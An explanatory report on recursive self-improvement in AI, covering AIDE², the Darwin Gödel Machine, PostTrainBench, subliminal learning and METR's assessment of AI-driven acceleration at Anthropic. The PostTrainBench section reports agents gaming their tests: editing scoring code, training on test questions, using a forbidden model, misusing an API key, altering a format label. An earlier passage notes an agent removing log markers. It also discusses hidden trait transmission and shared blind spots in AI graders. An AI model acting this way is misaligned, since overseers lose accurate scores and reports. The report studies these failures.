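Fixed tests that no agent can change also have a drawback. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains that improvement slows or stalls once an agent has learned everything that a fixed test can distinguish. Researchers at Cambridge, NVIDIA and Flower Labs have proposed a method to overcome this limit, in which the evaluators evolve along with the agents. But this reopens another problem, because the tests are then inside the loop. People could instead write harder tests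 from time to time, which is slower but keeps the evaluator outside.

### Is the improved agent a better improver?

Weco has its own scale of recursive self-improvement, separate from the five-level roadmap. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026, in Chinese) explains the levels. At Level 0, an AI system can run the loop, but people still improve the agent faster. At Level 1, the loop is a better use of money than human engineering. Level 2 requires the improved agent to be better at improving agents, and Level 3 requires progress to keep speeding up on the same budget. Weco claims only Level 1 for AIDE².

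The main support for that claim is that eight days of rewriting matched or beat two years of engineering. But the product of those two years did the rewriting. It also ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a model from April 2026 that the engineers didn't have for most of that time, and the first research agent inherited its basic design from people. Srikanth and colleagues don't give the run's total cost, so it can't be compared with the engineers' salaries. Another week of such rewriting is plausibly worth more now than another week of engineering, but the experiment didn't compare the two.

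Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive because each accepted rewrite becomes the code that the next round edits. However, in the notation of Liu and colleagues, the main run was repeated optimization, because the code being edited (X) changed seven times over the eight days while the agent editing it (the improver, I) stayed the same. The Darwin Gödel Machine does change its improver, since any agent in its archive may write the next one.

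Zhang and colleagues tested what this handover contributes by running a control experiment in which the first agent did all the rewriting. The best score was 39.0% instead of 50.0% on SWE-bench, and 28.0% instead of 38.0% on Polyglot. In the full system, 51.3% of the new SWE-bench agents (roughly 41) could still edit code, compared with 32.5% (roughly 26) in the control. The better editing tools are a likely reason, because an agent that replaces a few lines has fewer chances to break a file than one that must rewrite the whole file.

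This is the best evidence from either project that improved agents make better improvers. But in another control, where the system had no archive and each agent could rewrite only the latest working version of itself, the best SWE-bench score was 23.0%, hardly better than at the start. A fixed rewriter with an archive did far better. Letting improved agents do the rewriting helped only when the system could also go back to earlier versions.

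Weco tested Level 2 directly with what it calls the ignition test. It started six new runs of 50 rounds each from version 47. Version 47 was also the outer agent in three of them, and the human-tuned agent was the outer agent in the other three. The average final grades were 0.780 for version 47 and 0.782 for the human-tuned agent. Version 47 got close to its final grade after about 20 rounds, compared with about 40 for the human-tuned agent. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 reports this as faster progress with no higher ceiling. Srikanth and colleagues rightly don't think three runs per agent can establish even the difference in speed.

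The test also leaves out the most informative comparison, which is between version 47 and AIDE₀ as the outer agent. It only compares version 47 with the human-tuned agent that produced it, which is the right comparison for deciding whether to promote version 47. Weco would also need runs with AIDE₀ to find out whether the rewriting made the research agent a better improver, because version 47 could be far better than AIDE₀ at this job and still only equal the human-tuned agent.

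A convincing experiment would give all three agents the outer role, with the same model, starting code and budget. Researchers would choose the measure of success in advance and grade the final products on tasks from outside the loop. They would also need many more runs. If final grades have a standard deviation of 0.01 between runs, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of about 0.008. With 20 runs each, it falls to about 0.003. At the pace of Weco's main run, 50 rounds take four days, so 20 such runs for each agent would take 240 days of machine time, not counting the outside tests. Parallel runs would finish sooner but would still have to be paid for. Even a clear win would show only one improvement in the improver, not sustained recursion.

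*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, one of several successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by the performance of its whole line of descendants. If agent A solves 30% of the tasks and its descendants average 45%, while agent B solves 40% and its descendants average 35%, A would be the better parent. This comes closer to measuring an agent's skill as an improver than its own score does, but A's descendants may also do well because they inherited good code, even if A is poor at rewriting code.

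Clune, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that fixed, handcrafted improvers limit how fast such systems can progress. They propose "hyperagents", which Srikanth and colleagues describe as systems that can also rewrite the routine that proposes rewrites. This removes a fixed part that both the Darwin Gödel Machine's controls and Weco's main run relied on for comparison, so separate tests of old and new improvers are more necessary.

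The system in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Tang, 2026) goes further by changing its model's weights. A single model designs teams of sub-agents, runs them, grades their work and then trains on the records. After two cycles, Qwen3.6-27B achieved 1.2 to 1.6 times as much per token of output on four open-ended benchmarks. Tang argues that the process is recursive because the improved model is also a better optimizer and evaluator. Two rounds of gains are consistent with that explanation, but an optimizer that never improved could also produce them if easy gains remained after the first round. Having the old and new models each improve the same team, with an outside evaluator grading the results, would help distinguish the two explanations.

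### What the separation changed

The six steps of a commission make the two systems easier to compare.

| Step | Darwin Gödel Machine | AIDE² |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a shortfall | An archived agent reads its own logs | The outer agent reads grades and test records |
| Write the order | The same agent proposes a feature | The outer agent proposes a change |
| Build | The same agent edits a copy of its code | The outer agent edits a copy of the research agent |
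| Test | Fixed programming tasks | Fixed research tasks with private scores |
| Install | Fixed rules for joining the archive | A fixed comparison of grades |
| Use | The new agent may write later ones | The new agent does research, and the outer agent keeps its job |

No person approves individual rewrites in either system, but people chose the models, tests, selection rules and budgets. Zhang and colleagues explicitly exclude the archive and its selection program from what they call the agent's "own code". Both systems also leave the old program intact when they produce a new one, so the files alone would show one program writing another in either case.

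Chen and colleagues complain that terms such as "self-refine" and "self-evolve" conflate very different ambitions. In *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*, Weng (2026) writes that the feedback loop of recursive self-improvement can mean either that a model rewrites its own weights or that it improves the pipeline that produces a better successor. AIDE² easily fits the second meaning, even though none of its agents rewrote itself in the main run.

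The two systems behave differently in the last row of the table. A bad rewrite in AIDE² wastes one round but can't damage the agent that writes the next one. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, nearly half of the new agents couldn't edit code, and without an archive, a damaged agent would have to write the next rewrite. The archive provides much of the protection that AIDE² gets from its separate outer agent. Because that agent is separate, a good rewrite in AIDE² can't make the next one better either, an effect that seems to have added about ten points to the Darwin Gödel Machine's score.

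Weco's ignition test happens to compare an agent rewriting its own code with one rewriting another agent's. In three runs, version 47 began by rewriting a copy of its own scaffold code. In the other three, a different agent began by rewriting version 47. The final grades differed by 0.002. With only six runs, a modest effect could have gone unnoticed, but nothing suggests that an agent behaves differently because the code it is rewriting is its own.

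The separation in AIDE² therefore affected behaviour through the decision to leave the outer agent in place. It did not by itself prevent gaming, which depended on what the agents could see and edit. Srikanth and colleagues propose promoting an improved agent to the outer loop only if it does that job better than the agent that produced it. If a program applied that rule automatically after each run, AIDE² would select its own rewriter, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine already does, and the separation would no longer limit either agent.

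## PostTrainBench: agents ordered to train a model

The Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² don't change their models' weights, but every task in *PostTrainBench*, a test from March 2026, requires an agent to change a model's weights. Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents small base models and told the agents to post-train them. A base model has learned only to continue text. Post-training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions, usually through further training on examples of good answers.

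In PostTrainBench, the researchers choose which weakness to fix, write the order and run the final test. The agent does all the work of training the model, but nobody installs it afterwards.

### Ten hours on one processor

Each order names one of four base models, the largest with about 4 billion weights, and one of seven tests, so an agent has 28 orders to fill. The tests cover school maths, competition maths, graduate-level science, coding, creative writing, health advice and function calling, which means turning a request into a correctly written command for a program. For each order, the agent gets unrestricted internet access and ten hours on a single H100, a powerful graphics processor. It gets no training data, starter code or suggested method, and it can't ask anyone for help.

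The agent may run the target test during those ten hours to check its progress, but it may not train on the test's questions or answers, alter the testing code, or start from any model except the one it was ordered to train.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train Gemma-3-4B to do well on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. The base model solved none of the 20 exercises the agent first tested it on. The agent found a public collection of programming examples, wrote a filter to remove any that matched the test, and began training on about 203,000 of them. The training timed out nearly six hours later, well short of finishing. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, finished a shorter run, tracked down a missing configuration file and reached 28.7%. A last round with 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%. The whole run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in fees for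 Claude.

Although the agents could use any training method, they all relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Only Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and they used it as a second stage. The agents put most of their effort into choosing data and adjusting settings.

### Scores against the developers' own models

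The developers of all four base models have also published post-trained versions, which serve as the standard of comparison. To combine the seven tests, Rank and colleagues give test i a weight proportional to

wᵢ = 1 / (score of the developers' version − score of the base model)

and scale the weights to add up to 1. A test on which the developers gained little therefore counts for more. They gained 27.5 points on competition maths and 83.5 on function calling, so a point in competition maths is worth about three times as much.

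The table gives the March averages across the four models, in percent, for five of the tests and overall.

| Model | Overall | Function calling | Science | School maths | Coding | Competition maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' versions | 51.1 | 85.0 | 36.2 | 87.0 | 71.5 | 29.2 |
| Trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 75.9 | 25.5 | 41.0 | 24.7 | 5.0 |
| Base models shown a few examples | 18.1 | 1.7 | 22.6 | 45.0 | 31.5 | 5.1 |
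| Base models | 7.5 | 1.5 | 8.5 | 20.4 | 12.8 | 1.7 |

Opus 4.6, the best agent, tripled the base models' score but still scored far below the developers' versions. Agents improved quickly, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored only 9.9%.

About 60% of Opus 4.6's gain came from two tests, function calling and science. Random guessing scores 25% on the science test, but the base models scored 8.5%, largely because they answered in the wrong format. Training raised their score to roughly the level of guessing.

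In the third row of the table, Rank and colleagues tested the base models with a few worked examples in their prompts and no training. Only the five best agents beat that score. On the six tests other than function calling, the prompted base models did slightly better than the models trained by Opus 4.6, contributing 18.0 points to the overall score against 17.5. A customer who compared the new component only with the raw base model would not see that a longer prompt could mostly replace the ten hours of training they had paid for.

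Agents did beat the developers in a few cases. On function calling, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89%, against 67% for Google's own version, and an agent trained SmolLM3-3B to 91%, against 84% for its developer's version. Google was building a general assistant, whereas the agent only had to do well on one test and could let everything else deteriorate. Rank and colleagues also count a third win, 33% against 31% on the science test, but with only 448 questions, a two-point difference is well within chance.

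Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench*, a short guide to the benchmark, treats the overall score as a measure of broad post-training competence. The competence is broad in that the agent has to train models for many kinds of task, but each of the 28 resulting models only has to be good at one.

### Results from November 2026

Newer agents have closed much of the gap. *TrainExplorer* (2026), a paper on planning such training more systematically, reports results for three of the four base models, with the tests weighted the same way. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B.

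| Version of Qwen3-4B | Overall | Function calling | Health advice | Creative writing | Competition maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' version | 44.8 | 84.0 | 29.6 | 49.2 | 26.7 |
| Trained by GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.5 | 93.5 | 27.5 | 13.6 | 15.0 |
| Trained by Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.8 | 47.0 | 32.6 | 37.2 | 16.7 |
| Trained by Kimi K3 | 30.3 | 0.0 | 34.9 | 28.5 | 18.9 |
| Trained by GPT-5.5 | 27.5 | 46.0 | 20.9 | 8.0 | 5.0 |

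GPT-5.6 Sol closed 79% of the gap between the base model's score of 4.5% and the score of the developers' version. Opus 4.6 had closed 36% in March, but that figure is an average across four base models, so the two aren't strictly comparable. Creative writing and competition maths account for about 70% of the remaining gap. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the gap has probably narrowed further.

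Worked examples are still competitive with training. In the March measurements, the untrained Qwen3-4B scored 31.7% overall and 67.7% on coding when given worked examples, while the model that GPT-5.6 Sol trained scored 56.1% on coding.

An agent's average score is also a poor predictor of how it will do on a particular order. Kimi K3 beat the developers on health advice but made no gain on the function-calling order. An orchestrator that chose its development service by overall score would sometimes get a very poor result.

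In the conference summary of *PostTrainBench*, the researchers ask whether AI can "improve AI without human help". The benchmark covers only part of that question, because the small models it produces never train anything, so one round can't improve the next. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) goes further by training a model to do post-training. RSI-Dojo generates large numbers of post-training tasks, collects records of agents working on them, and uses those records as training data. The order then changes the development service itself, which is the deepest of the four depths. Finding out whether this makes the service better at training its own successor would require the comparison of old and new improvers that AIDE²'s ignition test attempted.

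### How agents broke the terms

In early trials, with simpler instructions, one agent edited the testing software to raise its score and another downloaded the developers' finished model instead of training the base one. Rank and colleagues tightened the instructions and added a judge, an agent running GPT-5.1 Codex that reads the code from each run to decide whether it trained on the test or used a forbidden model. If the judge finds either, the run gets the base model's score.

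In a later group of agents, the judge found 23 cases of training on test material across five agents. In one of the cruder cases, MiniMax M2.5 loaded the entire science test, repeated it ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit. Other cases took more effort, such as placing test questions among supposedly synthetic examples. Opus 4.6 once copied exercises and changed only the function names.

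Opus 4.6 had 84 runs and accounted for 12 of the 23 cases. Eight of those cases occurred in its 12 runs on the coding test. Rank and colleagues infer that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. Their evidence for a general pattern is weak, because Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked second in the benchmark and had no violations.

Some breaches don't look deliberate. The public copy of the function-calling test stores its questions under the label "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly took them for training data. (This agent also produced the 89% on function calling. That run must have passed the judge, because failed runs get the base score.) In other cases, agents used public datasets that already contained test questions, which can happen to careful people too.

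Rank and colleagues gave agents a key to OpenAI's models for scoring and forbade any other use. About two and a half hours into a run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it couldn't use the key to generate training data. With about three hours left, after hours of failed training, it used the key to generate training data. The researchers think the rule had dropped out of the agent's context, the limited stretch of text a model can process at once. If so, the agent lost track of the rule more than it chose to break it. When an order states its terms only at the start of a long job, the agent may no longer have them by the end.

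In another run, Gemini 3 Pro trained a model with the wrong conversation format, so it changed a label in the model's settings to make the testing script apply a different one. It disclosed this change in its final message. The judge's two questions covered neither this trick nor the misuse of the key. The researchers found both in the agents' records.

It's also hard to say where diagnosis ends and cheating begins. Opus 4.6 studied which function-calling questions its model had failed, by number, and wrote training examples aimed at those failures. Rank and colleagues class this as contamination. But the judge's instructions allow an agent to look at test questions as long as it doesn't train on them, and any commission starts from failures. For example, a development service for a support desk is doing its job when it reads failed Portuguese replies and writes exercises to correct them.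 But if those replies come from the acceptance test, the pass rate stops measuring how well the translator handles new customers.

### What a test score can't tell the customer

An orchestrator that sees only scores would have ranked the cheating runs among the best. The judge could catch them because it had the code and the training data, which a customer buying a finished model may never see. A score doesn't show that a model memorized the questions, just as the score in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment didn't show that an agent had removed its log markers.

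Ordering several candidates and keeping the best makes this worse, even though competition between suppliers normally protects a buyer. Suppose each candidate has a 14% chance of having trained on the test, as Opus 4.6's runs did, and that contaminated candidates always outscore clean ones. An orchestrator that orders one translator then has a 14% chance of installing a contaminated one. If it orders five and keeps the highest scorer, that chance rises to 1 − (6/7)⁵, or 54%, because one contaminated candidate among the five is enough to win.

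Test messages that the builder has never seen would expose memorization, but not damage to behavior the order didn't cover. A translator that reaches 88 percent on new Portuguese messages may have become worse at Spanish or ruder to customers, and a test of Portuguese accuracy won't detect either change. The translator may also have picked up habits from whoever wrote its training data.

### Traits that travel through numbers

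A model trained on another model's answers picks up some of what they contain, and it can also pick up traits that they don't mention. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this second effect in July 2025 and called it subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely follow the original procedure. They tell a "teacher" model that it loves wolves, for example, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard replies that contain anything except numbers and separators, and keep 10,000 valid examples. They train a "student" model on these examples without giving it the instruction about wolves. They then ask the student 50 differently worded questions about its favourite animal, 100 times each, and count the answers that contain "wolf".

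Qwen2.5-7B named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training on the numbers and in 50.4% afterward under one setting, though nobody could have spotted the preference by reading the data.

Cloud and colleagues linked the effect to teacher and student starting from the same base model or from closely matched ones. A toy model with two weights, a and b, both starting at zero, shows why that might matter. The numbers the model outputs depend on a + b, while its preference for wolves depends only on b. Training a teacher copy to prefer wolves raises its b to 1, which also raises its a + b to 1. A student copy then trains on the teacher's numbers. Because the two weights affect the numbers equally, training raises each of them to 0.5. The student then reproduces the teacher's numbers perfectly and has half of the teacher's preference for wolves.

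A model from another family might produce its numbers from weights unrelated to wolves, so it would learn the same numbers without changing its preferences.

The argument extends to real models as long as the changes are small. Let Δ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let J describe how the numbers respond to each weight. One small training step, of size ε, moves the student's weights by εJᵀJΔ. The overlap between that step and the teacher's own change is

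Δ · (εJᵀJΔ) = ε |JΔ|²

which can't be negative. The step may be too small to matter, but it never points away from the teacher. With a student from a different base, J and Δ describe different networks and the guarantee is gone.

Nief and colleagues don't test this condition. Their teacher is the student's own model with an extra instruction, so the two share an origin in every run. The argument also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but in this study they haven't.

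### When the effect disappears

Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile and depends partly on how the student is trained. They used LoRA, a method that saves computing resources by freezing the model's weights and training a small add-on to each weight matrix. A number called the rank sets the add-on's size. A matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns holds 16 million weights, but an add-on of rank 8 has only 64,000 (2 × 4,000 × 8).

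The rate at which the student named wolves rose to 20.8% at rank 8 and 50.4% at rank 32, then fell to 22.0% at rank 256 and 10.3% at rank 512. The rates for other animals peaked at other ranks, and dolphins showed no effect at any rank. When the researchers trained all the weights instead of an add-on, the transmission disappeared. The toy model partly explains why. If 100 weights influenced the numbers equally, instead of two, b would rise by only 0.01, because the student would have many other ways to fit the numbers. The toy model doesn't explain why very small add-ons also transmit little.

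The effect also depends on the instructions given to the student during training and later use. The table shows the percentage of answers that named wolves, all at rank 32. "Qwen's" and "ChatGPT's" refer to one-line openings that identify the model as that assistant.

| Opening during training | Asked with Qwen's | Asked with none | Asked with ChatGPT's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
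| ChatGPT's | 0.7 | 13.0 | 95.7 |
| None | 2.3 | 16.0 | 18.8 |

The preference is strong only when the opening used with the question matches the one used in training. Nief and colleagues traced much of the preference to the name "Qwen". When they switched the add-on off at that word and left it on everywhere else, very little of the effect remained.

Replications in other models have had mixed results. Schrodi and colleagues found subliminal learning in Google's Gemma 3. Nief and colleagues also found it there, but not in Llama 3.1. The original experiments found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, which the researchers had to train through OpenAI's service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models, so outsiders can't check whether LoRA explains those results too.

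Schrodi and colleagues also showed that the signal lies in the few places where teacher and student would have chosen different digits. Skipping those places during training removes the effect. This defence is more useful than reading the data, but it requires comparing the teacher's and student's predictions throughout the data.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to transmit behaviour. That is a fair description of deliberate transmission, but it is less reassuring for a customer who wants to avoid transmitting a trait, because agents that train models often use LoRA. In PostTrainBench, GPT-5.3 Codex used LoRA for practically every order, while Gemini 3.1 Pro trained all the weights about two-thirds of the time.

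### An orchestrator that writes the lessons

Agents in PostTrainBench sometimes wrote training data themselves. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, made up health questions and suitable answers for Gemma-3-4B. Claude and Gemma don't share a base model, so subliminal learning is unlikely. Gemma could still have learned Claude's tone and its idea of good medical advice, but a reviewer can find both in the text.

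A support desk that runs on one foundation model is in a different position. Suppose its orchestrator writes 10,000 practice replies to train the translator as a LoRA add-on to that model, then writes another 10,000 examples the following month to train the grading model in the same way. The orchestrator and the two components it trains all come from the same model, the training method can transmit traits, and the desk will naturally train each component with the instructions that component will use at work. If the orchestrator tends, for example, to treat a polite reply as a correct one, the translator and the grader could both acquire that tendency without anyone ordering it, even if it appears in none of the 20,000 examples.

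This is an inference. Nief and colleagues studied favourite animals, trees and bands in models with 4 to 8 billion weights, not ways of judging replies. Their data were random-looking numbers, while a real order would use ordinary text, whose visible content might swamp any hidden signal or add to it. None of these experiments trained several components from one orchestrator and then looked for a shared trait. The mechanism is real and its conditions are common, but the size of its effect in a working system is unknown.

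A shared disposition would matter most between a component and its evaluator. Suppose the translator gets 10% of its replies wrong and the grader misses one error in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of all replies are wrong and unnoticed. Now suppose half of the translator's errors come from a disposition the grader shares, so the grader never flags them. Those errors make up 5% of replies, and the grader still misses a tenth of the other errors, which adds 0.5%. Wrong and unnoticed replies rise from 1% to 5.5% of the total, and the pass rate goes up, although the translator is no worse than before.

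Using a different base model for the grader would remove the shared origin, but not any habits that both models learn from visible text. The acceptance test also has to use the instructions that the component will have when deployed. The student that named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with Qwen's opening did so in only 12.9% without an opening, so an evaluator that left the opening out would have noticed little wrong.

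## Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026: models that help build the next models

At Anthropic and OpenAI, the model produced in one round of development is used to develop the next, whereas the small models that agents produce in PostTrainBench never train anything. Each laboratory is in effect a large system that orders its own successor, and its components include researchers and managers as well as models. Drexler expected this kind of automation to spread job by job, so the first question is which jobs people still do.

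The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced AI, published an outside account, *Technical primer*, on November 30, 2026. According to the primer, agents at AI companies write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects, AI systems also propose and test their own ideas. People still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. AISI uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean the full automation of this process, with no human intervention, so the term covers both closure and recursion.

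A new model goes through the same six steps as a new translator for the support desk. The table combines AISI's account with the companies' own.

| Step | At a laboratory | What models do | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice a shortfall | Set research priorities | Little so far | Choose the problems |
| Write the order | Propose experiments | Propose them in some projects | Define the goal and the scoring |
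| Build | Write code and run training | Write most of the code and fix failed runs | Direct and review |
| Test | Judge the results | Review code and grade work sessions | Decide which results to pursue |
| Install | Scale up, pause or release | Supply some of the evidence | Decide |
| Use | Start on the next model | Do a growing share of the work | Assign the tasks |

### Who chooses the work

OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines this as a system that does clearly specified research jobs for the people directing it, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The milestone therefore measures the length and difficulty of the assigned jobs a system can do, and a system could reach it without ever having chosen a worthwhile problem itself. OpenAI aims to have an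 automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Anthropic has tried to measure judgement more directly. Its *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes a test using 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour. Various versions of Claude, the company's model, saw only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. The rise is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

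Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the person had chosen badly. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Suppose a model took over every such decision, and the researcher would have gone wrong in a share w of them. Leaving ties aside, the model would win more than half of all comparisons only if

0.64w + 0.20(1 − w) > 0.5

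which requires w to be above 68%. Few researchers go wrong two times in three. On these figures Claude is more useful as a second opinion than as a replacement, and somebody still has to recognize when a second opinion is worth having.

Models do better at choosing experiments once somebody has chosen the problem. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open question in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a gap that a method closed:

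share = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. With a floor of 60 and a ceiling of 80, a result of 70 closes half the gap. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 an hour. They had perhaps ten times as many working hours as the researchers, so the result is weak evidence about skill per hour. But a laboratory can buy a lot of hours at that price. The agents designed every experiment, though people chose the problem and created the scoring rubric. The result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

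### Who writes the code and runs the training

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines, not their quality. In a March poll of 130 research employees, the median respondent said they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

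Polls like this are weak evidence. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey in May and objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions. METR's own research had also shown that calibrated answers are hard to get.

Thomas Kwa of METR infers more from the eightfold figure, though he notes that colleagues disagree with his assumptions. An engineer who spends half the day coding could at most double their output if coding took no time but each piece of code still needed the same planning and other work. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that the other work sped up too or, less impressively, that each line now needs less of it. One objection to Kwa's argument is that engineers may be testing more product ideas in code and finding good ones about as often as before.

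Claude also helps keep training jobs running. When a routine upgrade crashed tens of thousands of them, an engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic would normally expect it to take two to three days.

Anthropic's most useful measurement is a test that it repeats with every release. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. These multiples depend on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading them as speed-ups of real training.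 But because old and new models do the same task under the same rules, the test is good evidence that later models are better at this part of building models. It doesn't show how much of the advance came from the earlier models' work, because people and computing power also contributed.

### Who judges the results

If an engineer merges eight times as much code but reviews the same amount as before, the share that gets reviewed falls to an eighth of what it was. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes before they merge. The company estimates that reviewing every change this way would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents.

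A Claude model also decides which work sessions count as successes. By its count, 76% of sessions on the most open-ended coding tasks succeeded in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. If the judge and the worker share a disposition, as a translator and its grader might, the success rate could overstate the quality of the work. Anthropic ran the second set of 127 moments in its next-step test partly to check for bias, and the judge rated the researchers' answers higher in most cases. This shows that the judge doesn't always prefer another Claude's answer, but both models could still miss the same flaws.

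People still make the final decision. Under OpenAI's September statement, they decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system, and Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds relevant to the same choice. However, they need to know what a new model can do and how fast development is moving, and much of that information comes from measurements that models help produce.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

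METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look at those measurements. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, was at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's AI models, mostly to analyse the data. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

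METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) reported this as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, omitting the restriction to well-specified tasks. The restriction is important because choosing what to research is among the least well-specified tasks in AI development.

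The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 this score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

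METR also guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, though it thinks factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, it has sped up progress by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that this speedup is five months ahead of AI 2027, a scenario of rapid automation. With the same 80% share, METR's lowest and highest figures, 1.3 and 3, would give about 1.2 and 2.4.

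Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and said it aimed to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that it had lost this evidence and whether its findings depended on it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that the redacted parts include METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the full version.) Even people who saw the evidence could interpret much of it in several ways.

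Anthropic's public and private statements also differed. Its public risk report in August acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version called a factor above 2 plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

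### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra works backwards from the doubling to what it implies about Anthropic's researchers. A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, so on a logarithmic scale the two contributions add. Let s be the share of earlier progress that came from better algorithms. If compute keeps growing as before, total progress doubles only if algorithms improve

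(1 + s) / s

times as fast. That is 3 times if s is one half and 2.5 times if s is two-thirds, which matches the range that Cotra considers reasonable.

Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so tripling progress takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the figure at 4 to 9 times. A faster pace uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the figure today may be nearer 10, which would mean each researcher doing ten days' work in a day.

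Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times. The agreement is striking, but METR distrusts this sort of evidence, and the calculation depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. Under that assumption, labour would have to increase about sixfold for algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast. The required increase would be 3.7-fold if labour had a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.5, and 21-fold if it had a weight of 0.3.

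A doubled pace could be a single large speed-up, so it doesn't by itself show that each round makes the next one better. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. METR's results make the first link look much stronger than Davidson had thought. They also count against the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent any large speed-up, though the shortage could still matter later.

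Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the pace from rising further. Lifland and colleagues now all expect AI to make human researchers dispensable in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Davidson agrees that full automation of AI research is closer than it seemed, but calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". This caution seems right, since one year at double speed is little evidence of whether the speed will double again.

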